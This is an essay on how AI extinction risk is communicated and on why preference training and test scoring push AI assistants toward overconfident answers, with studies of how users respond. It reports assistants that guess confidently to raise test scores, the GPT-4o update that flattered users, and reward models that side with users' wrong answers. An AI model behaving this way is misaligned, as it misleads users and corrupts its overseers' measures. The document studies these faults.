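In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from superintelligence. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

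The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between ranges, and the median respondent moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 in that group raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Across the whole audience, the share who felt very or completely confident in their answers rose from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It may be, but the survey couldn't test whether the new estimates were more accurate.

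The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the talk from the effects of answering twice or feeling pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study.

None of these studies varied how confident the speaker was. Menon and Zhang varied the date, the AI Impacts polls varied the argument, and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme and the persuasive tactic. Everyone in the Harvard study heard the same talk. Advice on whether to sound confident or hedge about AI catastrophe therefore depends on experiments on other subjects, namely baseball, vaccines and sea levels.

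Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by showing everyone the same evidence and separately varying whether the speaker sounds assured or hesitant, gives a probability of 10% or 90%, and works for an AI company or a university. They would need about 9,000 participants, several times as many as any of these studies had, to reliably detect a difference of 3 percentage points in the share of people persuaded.

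### The case for plain conviction

Soares argued in a 2025 essay on courage that people who fear AI should say so without embarrassment, because listeners notice how a speaker seems to feel about a claim. In his view, listeners find extinction easier to take seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious problem than when the speaker mentions it apologetically, which suggests that it is a silly thing to believe.

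This advice is about how to speak, so speakers can follow it whatever probability they give. Hubinger's post, with its exclamation mark and its "we really do earnestly believe", is a good example. The advice also fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that listeners rate an adviser lower for saying "I am not sure" but not for giving a modest probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares sound more certain than Hubinger because they are more certain. They think that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so they would be misreporting their beliefs if they said "10%" to seem reasonable. Coxon accuses many executives and senior researchers of choosing words for the press "to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private. Van Zant's advisers, by contrast, claimed more confidence in public than they had. Both groups could be responding to incentives.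 An adviser with something to sell benefits from sounding sure, while an executive, like the analyst in Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputation model, may want to stay close to respectable opinion. Nobody can check Coxon's account of private conversations, but if he is right, insiders' public statements understate their worries.

But sincerity does not help an outsider decide whom to believe. Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 99% and LeCun puts it at zero. They are about equally confident, and they cannot both be right.

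### The case for measured warnings

In the International AI Safety Report, about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on AI risks to inform governments. The 2025 edition said that experts' views on losing control of AI ranged from implausible to likely, rather than giving a single p(doom).

A measured report lets readers apply their own standards. One minister may want to act on a 5% risk and another only on a 50% risk, and both need to know how strong the evidence is. A measured report also allows for surprises, so governments can keep using it after an expert changes their mind.

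Describing experts' disagreements carefully can also show where they agree. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, and sorting experts into "doomers" and "sceptics" would misdescribe them.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about concepts from AI safety research, and concluded that communication should start by explaining those concepts. But people may study AI safety because they are already worried, which would produce the same pattern. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship where Field also worked.

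The drawback of the measured approach is that audiences can treat disagreement as a reason to wait. Schneider and colleagues found that people relied less on an estimate when they read that the evidence was weak or disputed. Waiting is reasonable for a death rate that scientists will soon measure better, but it is riskier when stronger evidence may not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

### The charge of hype

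Some critics think that both approaches give the extinction claim more respect than it deserves. The computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that *agents*, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out, can become superintelligent on their own. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the real danger is much narrower and comes from agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safety checks and leave running unsupervised for days. He writes that companies could stop building these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

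Newport's argument is better than just calling the warnings marketing, because he identifies a practice that a government could restrict. With only a vague fear of "AI", a government wouldn't know what to regulate. He also recalls earlier false alarms, including one from a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

But Newport took Hubinger's probability as an admission of guilt. He writes that Anthropic's staff believe they are building a weapon of mass destruction that they "likely can't prevent" themselves from deploying by accident. Hubinger had said more than 10%, which doesn't mean likely, and Newport's title presents the risk as a threat. Although Newport rejected the forecast, he demanded action because of it and made it sound more certain than Hubinger had.

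Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and Axios reports that many people saw it as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. The marketing theory makes some sense, because a product that might end the world must be powerful, but it doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up his shares. Even if a company has a selfish reason to mention a danger, the danger can still be real.

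### False alarms and muted warnings

Exaggerating or downplaying a risk can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a set of safety rules would cost 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy and would halve the chance of one. The rules are worth adopting if the chance without them is above 2%. If it is 10%, they would reduce the expected loss by five times their cost.

A government that believes an honest estimate of a 10% risk of catastrophe should already adopt rules that sacrifice little, so a speaker gains nothing there by saying 90%. The exaggeration matters only for drastic measures, such as one that sacrifices 20% of what is at stake to halve the risk. That measure is worth taking if the risk is above 40% but not if it is 10%, so the speaker would be pushing the government into something the real odds don't justify. A speaker who says 1% to sound sensible causes the opposite mistake, because the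 government then turns down rules that the real odds do justify.

The calculation assumes that governments act on the numbers. If they hear anything below 50% as "it won't happen", an honest estimate of 10% will achieve nothing, and a worried speaker may feel entitled to exaggerate. The reaction to Hubinger is some evidence that exaggerating isn't necessary. Jain's poll suggests that it may not work either, since nearly everyone who already thought extinction likely still put other issues first.

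Understating a real danger is a worse mistake than raising a false alarm, because extinction is permanent, whereas a company can restart a project it paused by mistake. A false alarm can still do lasting harm if it delays a cure for people who are dying. The calculation above already includes the difference in stakes, which is why a 10% risk is enough to justify the rules. Forecasters who also raise the probability count that difference twice, as did the experts who told Tetlock that overestimating a danger was "the right mistake".

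False alarms can also reduce speakers' credibility, and the risk is greater for a firm warning than for a hedged one. Suppose a listener thinks a worried expert and a sceptic who puts the risk at practically zero are equally likely to be right. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. If the expert had put the chance of a catastrophe in that decade at 10%, the listener's confidence in the expert should fall only from 50% to 47%. If the expert had said 90%, it should fall to 9%. The book's title is harder to test this way because its claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence, so a safe decade in which nobody does would not count against it.

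Many listeners won't make that calculation. They will remember a warning that people might die and notice that they are still alive. They would get the same impression if precautions had prevented the disaster. And if a warning of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to give the speaker credit, so the public record can contain only failed warnings and undecided ones. People who issue such warnings can partly address this by adding forecasts that can be checked sooner, as Greenblatt did for Anthropic's timeline. Coxon's claim that AI would soon be able to "hack anything" could serve as such a forecast if he gave it a date and a test.

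## How training on human preferences and test scores can reward confident answers

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's judgments of their answers, so an assistant has an audience much as a human adviser does. If those people favor answers that sound confident, training can make the assistant overconfident. Test scores can have the same effect, because most tests of AI systems give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score.

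### From a rater's choice to an assistant's answer

A language model first learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that usually on people's preferences, a stage called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. A second AI model, the *reward model*, learns from many of these choices to score answers. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

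Reward models usually rest on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, one confident and one hesitant, and pick the confident one 60% of the time. A reward model that scored both answers equally would predict that raters pick each one half the time. To match the raters' actual choices, the model has to score the confident answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

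Developers train the assistant to score well but penalize it for departing from the original model, because otherwise it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best trade-off. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to give the confident and the hesitant version, and the confident one scores 0.405 higher, the new odds in favor of the confident version are e^(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, that is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. The assistant would give the confident version 98% of the time, although raters picked it only 60% of the time.

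| Raters who pick the confident version | Reward gap | Odds of a confident answer (β = 0.1) | Share of answers that are confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

If 60% of raters pick an answer because it explains the subject better, users will want that answer nearly every time, so developers have a good reason to train a model to give it that often. But the score does not record why raters picked an answer, so training amplifies a preference for confident answers in the same way.

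The 58-to-1 ratio is a theoretical optimum. Training would reach it only if the reward model had learned the gap exactly and developers continued training until the assistant could not improve its trade-off any further. In practice, developers stop earlier, and the two versions of an answer rarely differ only in tone. Whether real assistants become overconfident in this way depends on which answers raters choose, what reward models learn from those choices, and how far training follows the reward models' scores.

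### Raters are only mildly biased against doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four collections of comparisons that developers had used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt such as "maybe" appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

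Raters therefore seem to like plain statements best. That still favors confidence, because users take a plain answer like "It's Nouakchott" as a sign that the assistant is sure.

Even this mild preference may overstate the bias. The collections contained ordinary answers, not matched pairs that differed only in tone. Sources that hedge often do know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse. But even a small bias matters at the theoretical optimum. If the 9% means that raters split 54.5% to 45.5%, the odds in the calculation above would be about 6 to 1.

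Raters often can't check the answers they judge, so they may lean on confidence, as Sah and colleagues' participants did when they got no feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of raters' choices don't express a real preference, because people who have no opinion will still give an answer when asked. Removing the least consistent raters from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The data concerned harm, not confidence, but a rater with no real view of which answer is better could easily choose by tone.

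### Reward models penalize doubt more heavily

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models, including the top model on a public leaderboard. They wrote answers to general knowledge, reasoning and maths questions in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. A hedged wrong answer is better than a direct one because the hedge warns the user.

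All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking a right answer over a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged.

"I'm not entirely sure, but" is almost the same wording that Gaertig and Simmons's participants marked down in human advisers. Those participants did not object to "a 57% chance", but Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favour high confidence even when it is expressed as a number. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10). Reward models consistently rated the same answer higher when it came with high confidence, whether or not people had originally chosen that answer. Leng and colleagues did not test moderate scores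 of 4 to 6, which are closer to 57%.

Reward models learn from raters, but they can be more biased than the raters are. Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model that developers had trained on the four collections and found a much stronger bias against doubtful statements. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. According to the preference formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful statements means that raters would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the model and the raters, because Zhou and colleagues scored unfinished replies such as "I think it's", which raters would not normally see.

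Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people and reward models more carefully, though on other features of style. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version was longer, vaguer, more flattering, more like a list or heavier in jargon than the other. People then judged 100 pairs for each feature, and four reward models scored them. On average, having more of a feature correlated with slightly less approval from people (−0.12) but higher scores from a reward model (+0.36). For example, people preferred the version with more jargon in 21% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in about 48%.

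The reward models had apparently exaggerated weak patterns in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Some of the difference between the models and the human judges could also arise because the judges were not the raters who had labeled the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test expressions of doubt, so their results can't show how much of the bias against doubt comes from reward models. But together with Zhou and colleagues' scores, they suggest that reward models can add a good deal to the raters' own bias.

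The reward models also scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs, and their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. A vague answer here is one that makes many broad claims and supports none of them, such as "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health". It expresses no doubt, but it is hard to prove wrong, like the promise to "build back better". The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge, and they knew what the study was about.

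### How much of the bias reaches the assistant

Zhou and colleagues compared models from before and after preference training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the original model and the version trained on example answers both expressed doubt more often than emphatic certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed emphatic certainty more often. Leng and colleagues found a similar shift in the confidence scores their models gave to answers on a common-sense quiz. The scores varied before preference training, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale.

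But a model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated, because it may also be right more often. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. For Llama 3, one of their two models, preference training lowered this error in nine of 12 comparisons.

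The results on school maths problems suggest why. When Llama 3 worked through the problems step by step, preference training raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and cut its calibration error from 44 percentage points to 26. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 99% before training and almost 100% after, so it became less overconfident only because it got more answers right.

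An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the amplification story. They trained a small Llama model against a strong reward model, with a penalty weight of only 0.02 for departing from the original model. At that weight, a reward gap of 0.405 would give theoretical odds of more than 600 million to 1 in favor of the higher-reward answer. Yet the model's stated confidence did not change. Perhaps the gap was tiny for the answers this model gave, or training stopped long before the optimum. The developer's earlier training may also have already raised the starting model's confidence.

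Confidence rose only when the researchers added a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and did worse on open-ended trivia questions. Lamparth and colleagues argue that blocking one easy way to earn a higher score shifts training toward another.

Assistants may also pick up a confident style before any rater sees their answers. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that the frequency of words such as "maybe" depends heavily on the kind of text. A model trained on many textbooks and few conversations could learn to state things without hedging.

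These mixed results bear on a stronger claim about RLHF. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay, argues that assistants bluff because of how companies train them. In DeVilling's account, raters reward answers that sound helpful and sincere, so the assistant learns to make a good impression whether or not what it says is true. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech made without concern for the truth, and says that in RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training does nothing to favor it.

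The essay offers an argument and some examples but no measurements, and this claim goes too far. Raters do notice many mistakes, and Leng and colleagues' model became much more accurate at maths after preference training. But DeVilling usefully distinguishes between what a model could report about its confidence and what it tells the user. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70% in each answer, and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, users won't know that three answers in ten are wrong.

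### When users' ratings steered ChatGPT

Training a model directly on its audience's approval can make it flatter people, as happened at OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in small-scale tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

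The update included other changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. Tests by Fein and colleagues make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. The researchers took questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer highest, then added a user message suggesting a wrong answer. The five reward models they tested then favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

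Agreeing with users is a different fault from overconfidence, although an assistant that endorses a bad idea can make its user more certain of it. Flattery is also easier to notice. Users saw it, and their complaints ended it within days. A confident mistake can go unnoticed for much longer, because people usually ask about things they don't know.

### Tests that never penalize a wrong guess

An assistant can also learn to bluff without trying to please anyone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in exams. The researchers asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

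Some mistakes are very hard to avoid after the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from that stage should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, which is an example of *abstention*, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame this on the way developers score models.

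Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining even when *p* is 1 in 365. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth had more flexible marking, but might still have given "I don't know" a lower mark than an answer with invented facts.

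Their remedy is to take points off for mistakes. The test first sets a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) Someone who is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and someone who is 70% sure loses 0.2.

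Suppose two assistants take a test with 100 questions. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The cautious assistant leaves those blank. The bluffer guesses, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious assistant | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
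| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Under ordinary scoring, the bluffer looks like the better assistant, and a company that picks models by their test scores will release it.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, as some exams for people do. Otherwise a model would have to guess how cautious to be, and no single model could score best at every threshold. They also want to change the popular tests, because a separate test for invented facts would do little good if a model could lose a few points on it and gain many more by guessing on the others.

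This argument explains why models guess, but it is weaker at explaining why they sound sure. A grader that looks only at the final answer will give "Probably C, but I'm only 30% sure" the same mark as "C". Ordinary scoring therefore neither rewards nor penalizes a model for expressing doubt when it guesses. Kalai and colleagues also relied on mathematics and a survey of tests, and did not measure how much less a model would guess if its developers changed the scoring.

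### Training that pays for calibration

Developers also use right-or-wrong scoring in training itself. To teach a model to reason, they often give it problems with known answers and reward it with 1 point for each correct solution and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this reward. Their model had to state a probability *q* that its answer was right, and they subtracted the Brier score of that probability from the usual point. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

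*p* − [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its real confidence. It also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because *p*² grows with *p*. Suppose the best answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while one that states 100% earns 0.40. Under the ordinary reward, both would earn 0.70. The point for a correct answer is necessary because a model trained only on its Brier score could get a perfect score by giving obviously wrong answers with 0% confidence.

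Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets.

| | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
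|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a similar experiment on maths problems, calibration error was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one. The ordinary reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, which supports Kalai and colleagues' argument. However, the comparison somewhat favors the new reward, because only the model trained with it had practiced stating its confidence.

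Other researchers reward abstention directly. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, a model scores best by abstaining whenever it is less than 30% sure. If the reward for abstaining were too high, the model would rarely answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

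A fixed reward builds one level of caution into the model, but a person playing a quiz and a doctor checking a dose need different levels. Earlier methods required a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train one model to follow whatever confidence threshold it is given, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The method largely preserved the model's other abilities.

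Developers can also correct the reward model. Leng and colleagues used extra examples to train theirs to give highly confident answers a higher score if raters had chosen them and a lower score if raters had rejected them. In a second method, they left the reward model unchanged and adjusted its scores during training, adding a bonus for high confidence on better-than-average answers and a penalty for it on worse ones. On the common-sense quiz, Llama 3's calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary preference training, 0.12 with the first method and 0.05 with the second. Accuracy was about 77% in all three cases.

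The second method's result is less impressive than it looks. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right one only 58% of the time (counting ties as half), where chance would give 50%. The model had mostly learned to lower its confidence in all its answers, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. Damani and colleagues' model scored 69% on the same measure, so its confidence was a better guide to which answers to trust.

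Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They found a pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models and left their average accuracy on a general test unchanged at 70.1%. A similar correction for stated confidence doubled the link between confidence and correctness in one reward model, but at the same strength cut it by more than half in another, probably because the correction removed useful information along with the bias.

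Lamparth and colleagues' experience with the length penalty shows that correcting one bias can make another worse. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to rule this out.

The methods that reward correct answers also need questions with known answers. Trivia and school maths provide plenty of these, but nobody can yet mark an assistant's forecast of when AGI will arrive. Leng and colleagues' methods use raters' choices instead, but this ties the assistant's confidence to what raters like rather than to what is true. For long-range forecasts, developers would have to hope that good calibration carries over from questions with known answers. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, it carried over only in part.

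## How users respond to AI assistants that express doubt

Training on people's preferences can make an assistant sound surer than it should, but the people who later use it may or may not like this. Researchers can measure users' responses in at least three ways: whether they like confident answers more, whether they follow them more often, and whether they make better or worse decisions because of them.

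Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared language models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in those answers. A model assigns a probability to its answer, which researchers can often read but users normally don't see. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's usual explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

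The models' hidden probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than users' estimates did. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the hidden probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Users' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated the models' accuracy.

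Users overrated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across all levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the multiple-choice questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Users who had seen chatbots do better on ordinary questions would have overrated these answers even if they read them carefully. But the choice of questions can't explain why users were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

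In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording was surer, as they should be. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting mistakes. An assistant can therefore gain trust just by writing more, without claiming a certainty that users could later hold against it.

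### Better judgments but not better decisions

The wording in the second experiment was unrelated to how sure the model was. To simulate an honest assistant, Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Real users of an honest assistant might do better still, because they could learn over time that its expressions of doubt were informative.

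Yet the matching did not help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Suppose a question has four options, and an AI assistant correctly says that its answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the user knows nothing about the subject, each of the other three options has a 20% chance on average, so the user should still pick the assistant's answer. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can look it up, ask someone else or put off the decision.

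In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong ones. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

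Question format probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Kim and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer ended up with the right one. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who rejected a wrong answer still had three options to choose from.

Gaertig and Simmons's human advisers lost credibility when they used almost the same phrase as the search engine's "I'm not sure, but." The search engine's users had been trusting it too much, so losing some trust was an improvement. A company that judged the two versions by how much users trusted them would have picked the one that led to more mistakes.

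Trust and good decisions can also go together. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with an AI helper. People trusted the helper more, were more satisfied and played better when it expressed moderate uncertainty than when it expressed a lot or a little. This does not look like a simple preference for certainty, but the evidence is suggestive at best because the six groups had only about 26 people each.

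*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a research review, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A hurried user may doubt an assistant and follow it anyway. The review cites evidence that explanations can make people rely on AI more without improving their decisions. Prompting people to think harder may reduce overreliance, but it takes effort that they were often using the assistant to avoid.

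### Words, numbers and highlighted passages

Verbal hedges are easy to misunderstand. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take it to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. For instance, people think deafness is more likely than insomnia when a doctor calls each "possible", even if the two are equally common. An assistant that calls a serious illness "possible" could therefore alarm someone more than it should.

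Listeners tend to prefer numbers for expressing uncertainty, even though speakers tend to prefer words. But numbers can suggest more precision than an assistant has. "52%" sounds as though someone measured it, while people usually hear "50%" as a rough figure. People who are less comfortable with numbers may also misread them.

An assistant's expressions of doubt help users only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. When Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models, they found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some settings the models' use of hedging and emphatic words matched their accuracy perfectly, but in others the models worded their worse answers more confidently. In those cases, a user who relied on the wording would have done worse than one who ignored it.

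There is less evidence about how users respond to ranges from AI assistants. The ranges that helped advisers in Gaertig and Simmons's studies often came from a statistical model. A model that forecasts football scores is quite different from a chatbot that answers in fluent paragraphs, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

A chatbot can also show doubt about parts of an answer, for example by highlighting the words it is least sure of or rating its confidence in each step of its reasoning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different levels of detail with 192 people who answered difficult medical questions. How finely the chatbot broke down its uncertainty affected how much people relied on it and how they checked its answers.

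### What users learn from mistakes

Participants in Sah and colleagues' study were no longer influenced by an adviser's confidence once they could see whether the adviser was right. People who use AI assistants often don't find out whether an answer is right. In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, as Ulmer and colleagues recount. Someone who didn't look up the article would have had little reason to doubt most of these answers.

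References can reassure users as a confident tone does. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews research that found people tend to trust answers with references, even when the sources are irrelevant or don't exist. Their trust typically falls when they check the references and find them wrong. But users can check a reference, unlike a tone, and access to sources may help them identify wrong answers.

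Users seem to punish misplaced confidence when they can see the mistakes. In a betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), people decided how far to trust an AI system's answers. Even a few confident mistakes damaged their trust, which recovered very slowly. This fits the witness experiments by Tenney and colleagues, in which a single confident error damaged a witness's credibility.

Companies can't easily measure this damage from their own records. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes, a conversation log shows what a user typed next but mostly not what the user believed or did afterward. A user who accepts a false answer and leaves satisfied looks much the same in the log as one who accepts a true answer.

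### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Its test consists of hard questions that models have to answer from memory (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) says ordinary marking encourages guessing, so its overall score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

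The company calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, although only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, which count as right answers.

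In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A few weeks earlier, it was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

These figures come from different *effort settings*, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" and the Google models at "high". The setting can change the rate a good deal. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. The rate also depends on which questions are in the test. In September, Argon's rate was 15% on an older version (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), before the company removed questions that had become too easy.

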